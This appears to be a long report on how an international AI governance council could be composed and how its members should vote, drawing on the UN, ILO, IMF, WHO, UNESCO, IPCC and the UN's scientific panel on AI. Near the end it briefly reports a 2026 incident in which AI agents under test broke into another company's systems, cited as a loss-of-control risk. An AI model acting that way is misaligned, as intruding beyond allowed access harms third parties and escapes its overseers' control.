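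Some differences in values between countries are growing. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, followed 40 questions from the same survey across 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. The spread between countries' average answers grew for 27 of the questions. It grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it has slowed over time.

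This is consistent with Fischer and Schwartz, who studied broad priorities, because people can agree that relationships matter and still disagree about divorce. But it does mean that a national vote carries more information on some subjects than on others. A council would probably find differences between countries on whether chatbots may discuss sexuality, and might find more agreement on whether AI should leave people in control of their own lives.

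Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, but they found that countries whose citizens disagree more, such as India and South Africa, tend to have averages closer to the rest of the world's. India's average may therefore look typical while its 1.48 billion people disagree a great deal. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, which gives some support to regional seats.

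None of these studies measured opinions about AI rules, and a government's position can differ greatly from its citizens' average view. Still, the surveys are a better reason to let a country's delegates express different views than to abolish national seats. Delegates from one country could vote separately, as government, worker and employer delegates do in the International Labour Organization. Other designs would give people their own seats.

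### A directly elected assembly

In an elected assembly, voters choose the members and can remove them. The European Parliament, directly elected since 1979, is the largest international example. Germany has 96 of its 720 seats and Malta has 6. On current population figures, each German seat represents about 871,000 people and each Maltese seat about 92,000. Malta's advantage of about nine to one protects a small country while departing far less from equality than the UN General Assembly's rule of one vote per state. Turnout in the 2024 election was 51 percent.

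A world parliament of the same size would have one seat for every 11.5 million people, and 108 UN members would have too few people for a whole seat. Guaranteeing each state a seat would solve that, but it would take 193 seats before any were allocated by population.

The bigger difficulty is that many governments do not allow free elections. China's is one of them, and China has 17 percent of the world's people. The organisers could leave China's seats empty or let its government fill them, but either way the assembly would not represent people in China the way it represents people in Brazil.

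Online voting needs no polling stations but has drawn few voters. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, let internet users elect five of its directors in 2000, one from each region of the world. About 34,000 people voted, and ICANN gave up direct elections two years later. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, blames low turnout for the failure of that experiment. In the last vote, in 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users took part. People might care more about a council with power over frontier AI, but a small, organised group could easily win an election with turnout that low.

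### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly avoids campaigning by drawing its members at random, usually with adjustments to match the population in age, sex and education. Members hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups and write recommendations. The first global assembly met around the COP26 climate summit in 2021. Its organisers drew 100 places at random, with populous areas more likely to be picked. Local groups then found candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose the members. Governments at the summit did not have to respond to the assembly's declaration. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024) describes a later conference in Oxford that discussed making such an assembly permanent and included a workshop on an assembly for AI.

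A hundred people is a small sample for this purpose. Each would represent 83 million others, and the 97 smallest UN members would have three or four places between them. In a simple draw, a group making up 1 percent of humanity, about the population of Germany, would have a 37 percent chance of getting no member. With 1,000 members that chance would be negligible, but interpreting and running the discussions would cost much more.

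Lotteries also leave out people who refuse the invitation, cannot take time off work or lack a reliable internet connection. The organisers have considerable influence because they write the question and pick the experts. Members drawn by lot never face re-election, so nobody can vote them out for a bad decision.

Trial citizens' assemblies on AI have so far been advisory. Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* describes one held during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, in which 60 randomly selected citizens spent three weekends discussing AI in Europe. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five ways to organise a wider assembly. In one, citizens would review scientific reports and the results of AI summits. An existing council could adopt that version without changing its voting rules.

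In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a larger, three-stage process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Groups of people would then test the draft in live online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, change or replace the draft. Landemore expects the result to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court enforces it.

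Companies have already tried parts of this. Landemore cites a discussion that Meta organised in 2022 on harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and two more on generative AI in the following years, with more than 1,000 people each. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in one week. These trials show that the logistics are manageable, but much less about what humanity wants, because a random sample of 1,000 people would be a better guide to that than 81,000 people who already use one company's chatbot.

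Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early constitutions excluded women, and that countries built on them and corrected the exclusion later. The correction took generations in many countries, and Landemore argues for starting online because there may be very little time. The AI models that summarise the answers could add another bias. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with respondents to the World Values Survey in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. A council using this method would need people to check the summaries against the original answers.

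Frazier, a legal scholar, proposes letting a randomly chosen body make an actual decision, though only within the United States. After three months of training, 100 citizens would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions", documents that tell an AI model which values to follow. The pool of candidates would come from companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Choosing among finished texts is easier for non-experts than drafting one. But whoever controls the pool controls much of the outcome, and an international council has no federal contracts to offer as an incentive.

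### A constituent assembly

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants states to convene a constituent assembly for AI, a body that writes an institution's founding rules and then dissolves. The coalition is named after an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international authority. Under its plan, which appeared in 2024 as the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, citizens would directly elect 20 percent of the delegates and a lottery would choose 5 percent. Governments would presumably appoint the other 75 percent. The assembly would draft a treaty for an organisation with powers to ban dangerous AI and run a joint laboratory costing more than $15 billion.

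Votes in the assembly would depend mainly on population and gross domestic product (GDP). The initiative defends using GDP by citing differences in power and AI capability, and the more than three billion people who cannot read or have no internet access. The weight of GDP would fall to zero as literacy and internet access improve.

The plan gives no formula. If population and GDP counted equally, the United States, with 4 percent of the world's people and about a quarter of its output, would have roughly 15 percent of the votes. India, with more than four times as many people, would have about 11 percent. Weighting votes by GDP also fits poorly with the argument from literacy, because it takes votes from poor countries as a whole, including their educated citizens. It makes more sense as a concession to the countries whose consent the treaty needs.

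The initiative takes the American constitutional convention of 1787 as its model. But each state's delegation had one vote there, whatever the state's population or wealth, so the convention is a better precedent for meeting without everyone's agreement than for weighting votes. Under the plan, a small group of diverse states, perhaps seven, could begin the process. Early members would get temporary voting and economic advantages. If the United States or China joined, its participation would remain suspended until the other joined.

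That clause protects each power from facing the other's allies alone, but it also lets either power keep the other out by doing nothing. By spring 2024 the initiative had held talks with the UN missions of four African and South American states with a combined 120 million people, about 1.4 percent of the world's population. States have not convened the assembly.

### Votes for companies and civil society

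Companies build frontier AI, so some proposals would give them seats beside governments. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group, describes one in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. G20 members would found the forum with any other state that was home to an AI developer above a set level of computing power. The developers themselves would be full voting members, while academics and campaigners could only advise. The forum would agree on standards for national regulators to apply but would not make binding law.

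States together would have twice as many votes as companies together. Governments would therefore hold a majority, but companies would have a strong position when they agree. With 12 companies, for example, states would have 24 of the 36 votes, and the companies could win any simple-majority vote if they voted together and gained 7 state votes.

SCSP would also give each state votes in proportion to the number of qualifying companies it hosts, with at least one vote per state. These two rules conflict when few companies qualify. The G20 includes 19 countries, so in the same example their guaranteed votes would leave only five to reflect differences in capability. Counting companies also gives developers a reason to split, since a developer that became two qualifying firms would gain a vote for itself and might gain more for its government.

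*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would include companies, research institutes and civil society groups alongside states, and give governments a veto over basic ethical standards. Bayer argues that large technology companies already influence governments through lobbying, and that a formal seat would bring this influence into the open. Companies may also agree on technical standards when their governments are not talking to each other. But a company with a seat could still lobby governments in private, so it would have its own vote and some influence over its government's.

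Civil society seats could balance the companies, but someone has to decide which groups get them. At the UN, a committee of 19 states recommends which non-governmental organisations receive consultative status, which lets them attend and sometimes speak but not vote. Governments on that committee can spend years delaying applications from groups that criticise them. If an AI council left the choice to the groups, those with money and staff in Geneva or New York would have the advantage. A lottery among eligible groups would prevent both problems, although it might seat an organisation that knew little about AI.

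## Whether members vote on instructions or on conscience

A council's charter has to specify who decides how each member votes. In an instructed vote, delegates vote as their governments direct. Under a free mandate, members vote on their own judgement and nobody can give them binding instructions. They usually serve in a personal capacity, meaning as individuals rather than as representatives of a government or employer.

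### From the ministry to the vote

Suppose an AI council is about to vote on lowering the limit on computation in training runs. Governments need the text in advance. On the Executive Board of the World Health Organization (WHO), for example, sponsors should submit proposals at least 15 days before a session opens, according to WHO's *Basic documents* (2020). In each capital, one ministry takes the lead and consults the others. The industry ministry may worry about a national AI company, and the defence ministry about one in a rival country. Officials then write instructions that tell the delegate how to vote, which amendments to accept and when to consult the capital. If the text changes overnight, the delegate asks for new instructions or abstains.

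A delegate's vote counts as the state's vote even when it results from a miscommunication. In March 1980 the United States voted for a Security Council resolution on Israeli settlements. Two days later President Jimmy Carter called the vote a mistake, because the White House had approved it on the understanding that references to Jerusalem would be removed. The resolution still stood. A council could hardly work if it had to check whether every delegate had understood their instructions.

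Under a free mandate, a government typically nominates a candidate and the member states hold an election. The winner takes an oath or makes a solemn declaration, reads the evidence, listens to the other members and votes. The nominating government cannot order the member to vote differently and is not responsible for the member's vote. A member of an AI council could therefore vote for a lower limit that would stop a project in their own country.

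In practice, instructed and independent members can behave alike. Diana Panke, a political scientist who has studied negotiations in the UN General Assembly, found that diplomats from small states often work with late instructions or none, so some formally instructed votes are the diplomat's own decision. A member who is free to vote on conscience may also consult the government before every vote. The legal difference matters when the member and the government disagree, since a government can replace a disobedient delegate but should have no such power over an independent member.

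### Burke's argument

The classic defence of the free mandate is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774, just after the city's voters had elected him and one other member to Parliament. The other member had promised to obey the voters' instructions, but Burke refused to make that promise. He told the voters that their wishes ought to have great weight, but that a representative who gave up his own judgement to please them would be betraying them.

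Burke refused to be bound by instructions because he thought members could learn from debate, and an instruction written beforehand would settle the matter too early. He objected to an arrangement in which "one set of men deliberate, and another decide", with those who decide perhaps 300 miles from those who hear the arguments.

Distance matters less now, because a ministry can watch a debate live and send new instructions within minutes. But an AI council might have to consider evidence that its members could not send home. For example, a company might show the council confidential test results or details of how it trained a model, which it would especially not want a rival government to see. A ministry that instructed its delegate in such a case would be deciding without having seen the evidence.

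Another part of the speech gives less support to the case for independent members on an international council. Burke said that Parliament was "not a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests" but the assembly of one nation with one interest. An AI council would largely be a congress of ambassadors. Its members would all want to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but their interests would differ on who may buy advanced chips. Burke's reasoning therefore supports a free vote on virus risk much better than on chip sales.

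Burke's voters could also vote him out. He later supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many of them opposed, and he withdrew from the 1780 election when defeat looked certain. A council member who serves in a personal capacity may never have to answer to the people affected by the council's decisions.

Germany uses both kinds of vote. Under Article 38 of its constitution, members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, are "not bound by orders or instructions and responsible only to their conscience". In the other chamber, the Bundesrat, ministers represent the governments of the 16 federal states, and each state must cast all its votes the same way. In March 2002 two ministers from Brandenburg voted in opposite ways on an immigration law. The chair counted all four of Brandenburg's votes as in favour, which gave the law its majority. Nine months later the Constitutional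 Court struck the law down because Brandenburg had not cast all its votes the same way.

### Voting rules in existing organisations

International organisations use several versions of the two models.

| Body | Who votes | Whose judgement counts | Effect of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | One delegation per state | The government's | Mostly recommendations |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) conference | Four delegates per state, one vote each | The government's for two of them; the worker and employer delegates vote separately | A labour treaty binds states that ratify it |
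| International Monetary Fund (IMF) executive board | Directors, most of them for several states | The director's, after consulting the states | Decides on loans and IMF policy |
| UN Human Rights Committee | 18 experts | The expert's | Findings with no direct legal force |
| International Court of Justice | 15 judges, sometimes with extra judges for one case | The judge's | Judgments bind the states in the case |

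In the General Assembly, each government decides how to cast its state's single vote. In the ILO, which adopts treaties on working conditions, each state sends four delegates, of whom two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. Under Article 4 of the ILO's constitution, every delegate votes individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. Governments nominate all four, but must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. If a government sends an employer delegate without a worker delegate, or the reverse, that delegate may speak but not vote. This rule stops a government from giving employers a vote while leaving workers without one.

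Members who are independent of governments are not necessarily free to vote on conscience. A trade unionist at the ILO may face as much pressure from the workers' group as a diplomat does from a ministry. The same would apply to company or civil society delegates on an AI council. A company delegate who could lose his or her job over a vote would in effect be voting on the company's instructions.

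An IMF director who represents a group of countries must cast all the group's votes, which depend largely on the size of each economy, as one block. If half of a director's 20 countries oppose a loan, the director cannot split the vote. The objecting governments can have their views recorded, but their votes still go with the rest. World Bank directors cannot split their votes either, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its non-specialist author describes as rough. According to the same note, the IMF board rarely takes formal votes because the directors look for consensus. A small state in such a group may therefore have more influence while its director is working out a position than in a vote.

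The Human Rights Committee monitors a 1966 treaty on civil and political rights. Its members serve in their personal capacity, as the experts on the UN's AI panel do, and each publicly declares that they will act "impartially and conscientiously". Judges of the International Court of Justice use the same words in their declaration. Committee members take no part in examining their own state, but a judge may sit in a case about their own country. A state that has no judge of its nationality on the Court may appoint one for its case. States may be readier to accept a court with a judge who understands their position, but the rule also invites the suspicion that this judge is an advocate.

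### How two boards changed their rules

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, began in 1945 with a board whose members served as individuals. Its plenary, the General Conference, elected 18 delegates to act on behalf of the whole Conference and not as representatives of their governments. The early American members were distinguished public intellectuals such as the poet Archibald MacLeish, according to the blog post *US members of UNESCO Executive Board* (2011).

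The Conference ended this arrangement in Montevideo on 22 November 1954. Under the amendment in UNESCO's *Records of the General Conference, Eighth Session* (1955), each of the board's now 22 members would represent the government of their country, which would nominate a replacement if the member died or resigned. But the amendment also required members to use their powers on behalf of the Conference as a whole, without specifying which duty came first.

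*La U. N. E. S. C. O. en Montevideo*, Rafael F.-Quintanilla's Spanish account of the conference, describes a fierce fight over the change. Some delegates thought that universal culture was surrendering to reason of state. Egypt's delegate called the dispute a storm in a teacup because the amendment only confirmed what already happened. F.-Quintanilla agreed, noting that board members had to come from the official delegations anyway. The new board's political make-up was much the same as before, which supports this view. However, Spain had just won one of the two additional seats, so a Spanish observer had little reason to complain.

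Other events in Montevideo suggest that governments wanted tighter control. The US State Department had asked UNESCO's Director-General, an American, to dismiss several American staff members for political reasons. After a bitter debate, the Conference approved rules that demanded integrity and loyalty from staff and further restricted their political activities. The Soviet Union had also joined UNESCO that year and won the other additional seat. In that atmosphere, few large governments would have been happy to let board members vote on their own judgment.

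In 1991 Japan proposed further changes to make the board more efficient, according to the catalogue record of UNESCO's *Draft amendments to Articles V and VII of the Constitution* (1991). The Conference revised the rules that year and again in 1993. From then on the board's members were states, and the people who attended were their representatives. The constitution printed in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) provides for 58 member states on the board. Each should try to send someone qualified in UNESCO's fields and keep that person there for the whole term. These conditions are weaker than election by name, because the Conference no longer votes on the individual. When the United States returned to UNESCO in 2003 after 19 years away, it gave its board seat to its ambassadors to UNESCO.

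WHO's board made a similar change without any rewriting of WHO's constitution. Under Article 24, selected states choose board members who are "technically qualified in the field of health". For decades WHO took this to mean that members served in a personal capacity. WHO's *Review of the Constitution and regional arrangements of the World Health Organization* (1997) records a disagreement about this interpretation among a group of board members. One thought that members in fact represented their countries, and that pretending otherwise gave the board less authority than the executive organs of other agencies. Others replied that official representatives would have to consult their governments before each decision, which would slow the board considerably. Most of the group wanted to keep the existing interpretation.

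In 1998 the World Health Assembly, WHO's plenary, "clarified" that states should choose members of WHO's board as their representatives, according to WHO's staff manual. For the previous half-century, board members had been understood to serve independently, and Article 24 of WHO's constitution still refers to persons with technical qualifications. Because the same wording was read in opposite ways, founders of an AI council who want independent members should say so explicitly in the charter.

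Members of WHO's expert committees still serve in a personal capacity, as do the five members of the committee that oversees its finances and risks. States may suggest candidates for the oversight committee, but WHO told them in its invitation that independence was of paramount importance. Governments took control of the body that prepares WHO's budget and programme but left individuals in charge of advice and audit, probably because they cared most about the decisions that would cost them money.

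### Aid for governments, loyalty from judges

When a government controls a vote, another government can try to buy it. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker tested this by using aid records from 1946 to 2001 to compare what elected members of the UN Security Council received during their years on the Council with what they received in other years. American aid rose by 59 percent and UN aid by 8 percent when a country joined. The increase began around the time of the country's election, and aid fell again after it left.

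Kuziemko and Werker also counted newspaper reports to find the years when the Council mattered most. A typical developing country on the Council gained an average of about $16 million a year in aid from the United States, and about $45 million in the most important years. This pattern is hard to explain unless the aid was meant to influence the Council's members. But the study measured aid, not votes, so some governments may have been paid for votes they would have cast anyway.

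A government can sell its vote without passing the benefit on to its people. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied World Bank lending to 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received more projects, but not larger loans. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in 2010 that, over the two-year term and the next two years, the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5 percent relative to those of similar countries that had not served. Press freedom and democracy also declined in the member countries.

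Members who vote without instructions can still be loyal to their countries. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that the court's judges voted for their own state about 90 percent of the time. When their state was not involved, judges tended to favour countries about as rich as their own. There was weaker evidence that they also favoured countries with similar political systems and cultures.

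Because several judges hear the same case, the study could compare a judge from one of the two countries with colleagues who saw the same evidence. This makes it unlikely that states won simply because they had good cases. The comparison cannot show whether the judges gave in to pressure or sincerely found their own country's arguments convincing after a career in its legal system. The bias also decides fewer cases than a reader might expect from the 90 percent figure, since each judge has only one vote among many and the other side often has a judge too.

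Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) reached a more favourable conclusion about the European Court of Human Rights. Voeten analysed judges' dissents and found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, but judges from formerly communist countries were more likely to rule against their own state and others like it. His results may differ from Posner and de Figueiredo's partly because the two courts hear different kinds of cases. The European court mostly hears individuals' complaints against governments, while the World Court decides disputes between states, which put more strain on judges' loyalty to their own countries.

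Both patterns would probably appear in an AI council. An independent expert from a country with a leading AI company might judge a foreign model fairly but a domestic one much less fairly. The Human Rights Committee's rule that members step aside when their own state comes up would be a simple precaution. But because only two or three countries are building frontier AI, the rule would regularly exclude some of the people who know the most about it.

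### Protecting a free vote

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can have at most two of three things: independent judges, published individual votes and judges who must seek reappointment. If governments can see how a judge voted and can also refuse another term, the judge has a reason to please them. This is the case at the World Court, which publishes votes and lets judges stand again after nine years. The European Union's Court of Justice also has renewable terms but keeps its judges' votes secret. The European Court of Human Rights publishes votes but since 2010 has allowed judges only one term. Any AI council whose members were free to vote on conscience would face the same choice.

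A secret ballot protects members from punishment for their votes and makes bribery riskier for the buyer, who cannot check how a member voted. According to WHO, a majority on its board can choose a secret ballot for any matter except the budget. But the board makes that choice by a show of hands, so a government pressuring members can see who voted for secrecy.

Secrecy also hides votes from the people the members serve. At the International Whaling Commission, Japan repeatedly proposed secret ballots while critics accused it of winning small states' support with aid. Under its proposal, citizens of those states could not have learned how their governments voted. Secrecy does not always stop bribery either. Members of the International Olympic Committee choose host cities by secret ballot and may not take instructions from governments. In 1999 the committee expelled six members, and four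 others resigned, over gifts from the group behind Salt Lake City's winning bid for the 2002 Winter Games. The donors apparently thought the gifts were worthwhile even though they could not check the ballots.

A member who serves a single fixed term has no need to please the government that controls the nomination. The European Court of Human Rights moved from renewable six-year terms to a single nine-year term in 2010, and Øyvind Stiansen concluded in a 2022 article that the change made judges more independent of their home governments. The drawback is that nobody can reward good work with another term. Members will also need a job afterwards, and one who hopes to work for an AI company may start trying to please it well before the term ends. Banning such jobs for a few years would help, but some of the best candidates would then refuse to serve.

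Governments should not be able to recall members, because a long term offers little protection if they can end it early. The World Court can dismiss a judge only if all the other judges agree that he or she no longer meets the conditions for the post, and it has never done so. Such a rule leaves a council stuck with members who are lazy or out of date. Falling out of date is a serious risk in AI, since an expert elected in 2017 for nine years would have been judging the models of 2026 by the end of the term. Terms of four or five years would suit the subject better.

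**Immunity.** Governments can still pressure individuals through the police, the courts or control of their passports. Romania did this to Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian member of a UN human rights body who was writing a report on young people's rights. From 1987 it kept him from travelling to Geneva and told the UN that he was ill. On 15 December 1989 the World Court advised unanimously that UN experts have immunity even against their own state. A revolution overthrew the government a week later, before the advice could take effect. Immunity can also shield a member who has broken the law, so the organisation needs the power to waive it, but the member's own government should not have that power.

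If the council publishes members' reasons, outvoted members can explain themselves, and readers can judge whether a member is following the evidence or a government. But publication may also make discussion more cautious. In 1993, the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared but were more reluctant to disagree with their colleagues. The three economists judged that the better preparation mattered more. An AI council could get some of the same benefit by publishing reasons after a delay, although five years would be far too long for a decision about a frontier model.

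### Findings and commitments

Independent members may reach a wise decision that no government carries out. Company AI ethics boards can face a similar problem on a smaller scale. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment. In 2022 the company announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan but also removed most of the company's critics from the board.

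An international council of independent experts would have difficulty getting governments that have armies and data centres to follow its decisions. Delegates who vote on instructions have at least involved their governments in the decision. If a ministry has approved a lower cap on training runs, it has probably also asked who will enforce the cap and what it will cost.

Free votes can bind governments that have agreed to this in advance. World Court judgments bind the states in a case because those states accepted the Court's authority by treaty or declaration. Even then, a state may refuse to comply when the stakes are high. In 1986 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, with the American judge among the three. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. A leading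 AI power might likewise reject a council's order to stop a training run.

The usual reply is to use free votes for findings, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether a training run went over the agreed limit, because a government's wishes have no bearing on whether a finding is true. Members vote on instructions when the council makes commitments, such as setting the limit or paying for inspectors, because governments have to carry them out. Forethought, drawing on a 1980 article by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, adds a practical reason for using experts. The technical unions of the nineteenth century could adopt majority voting partly because technical experts accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did. The unions also dealt with narrow matters, so losing a vote mattered less.

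The ILO separates the vote on a text from the commitment to follow it. Its delegates vote individually on a new labour treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority. Each member state must then put the treaty before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, but it is free not to ratify. The United States has ratified only 14 of the more than 190 treaties adopted. Low ratification may be tolerable for labour law, where one country can protect its workers even if another does not, but it would be a poor result for a limit on dangerous training runs, because developers could escape the limit by moving to a country that has not ratified it.

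The division is also harder to keep when a finding has automatic consequences. Suppose a treaty required a company to stop training whenever two thirds of 15 independent experts found its model too dangerous. Six experts could block that finding, so a government with a lot to lose would only have to influence six people. Deciding what is "too dangerous" also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which expertise alone cannot settle. Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand on the tests and on which results count as a failure. The experts would then decide only whether a model had failed.

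Governments might still want a way to correct a bad finding. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the executive council can call off an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. An AI treaty could similarly let the experts' finding stand unless three quarters of the member governments voted to set it aside. The experts could then vote freely, and a government that wanted to protect its own company would have to persuade most of the others openly.

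## Scientific panels of independent experts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first global standing body whose only job is to make findings about AI. Its 40 members review existing research on AI's capabilities, benefits and harms. They publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs on subjects they consider urgent. They cannot set rules, prescribe policies or study military uses of AI.

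### How the UN chose the members

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the selection rules. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions, disciplines and genders. He had to consider governments' nominations but did not have to accept them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

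The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 candidates from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. About 1.5 percent of the candidates made the Secretary-General's final list, which had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany had two members each.

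Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity for three years. According to the panel's first report (2026), each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They have the legal status of UN experts on mission, which the International Court of Justice upheld for Dumitru Mazilu against his own government.

Candidates also had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the Assembly did not specify who should judge these disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must step aside. The limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating the panel, but it does not limit the total number from industry. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members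 whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. These members may know things about frontier models that no university researcher does, but they also have to assess the risks of products that their employers sell.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. The Assembly often appoints experts without a vote, and it filled two posts in a UN inspection unit that way at the same meeting.

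The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and described the selection as "non-transparent" (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

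The objection about authority does not fit this panel well, because the panel has no authority over anyone. It would be more relevant if a later treaty made the panel's findings trigger restrictions. The objection about selection is stronger, because governments had to accept or reject all 40 people as a single list. Ukraine objected only to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of what it described as close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, but it could not vote against him alone. Separate votes would have let Ukraine do so, but they would also have let rival governments vote down each other's scientists.

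Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and asked for developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance. Mexico praised the balance of the list. China wanted the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, although the panel takes no instructions. The United Kingdom made the most practical request, asking the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

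Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel although their government voted against it. If members represented governments, the United States could have kept both off the panel, leaving it to assess AI without anyone from the country that leads its development.

### How the first report handled disagreement

The founding resolution contains no procedure for settling disputes between members. According to Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel therefore had to write its own rules while writing its first report. It first met on 3 March 2026 and elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. To write the report, the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

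They describe the result as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

The report shows where studies conflict, but disagreements among the panel's members are much harder to find in it. For example, it notes that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also lists questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as how much AI raises the risk that a private group could deliberately cause a pandemic.

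In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden regard this as a failure to do part of the job, because the panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. They want the panel to say what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also think its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. They ask the panel to publish its method for choosing topics, since it is hard to check for such influence without one.

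An AI panel that publishes only what nearly all 40 members accept could understate a danger, and climate science provides an example. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out the effect of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets sliding into the sea, because scientists did not understand well enough how quickly they might start to do so. The IPCC disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the numbers could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the emphasis on consensus had obscured the more extreme possibilities.

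The panel's first brief avoided some of this problem by separating evidence from forecasts, so that members who disagree about the future can still sign the same account of what has already happened. It examined an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief sets out what the incident showed and, separately, what more capable agents might do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Bengio said at an event that day that experts still disagree about what they can plausibly infer from the evidence about future risks, The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’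 rhetoric on risks*.

### Line-by-line approval in climate science

Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC. They agree on the outline of each report and nominate many of its authors. Scientists write the chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, to approve the summary for policymakers one sentence at a time. They normally continue until nobody objects. The authors check that each sentence still matches the chapters, which governments accept without editing line by line. If the delegates cannot agree, a government may have its differing view recorded.

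This procedure can get reluctant governments to accept an unwelcome finding. In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both major oil exporters, resisted a sentence in the scientists' draft that called the human influence on the climate "appreciable". After a long argument, the delegates settled on "discernible". The new word was weaker, but other governments could point out that the oil exporters had accepted it.

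Acceptance of this kind does not always last. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

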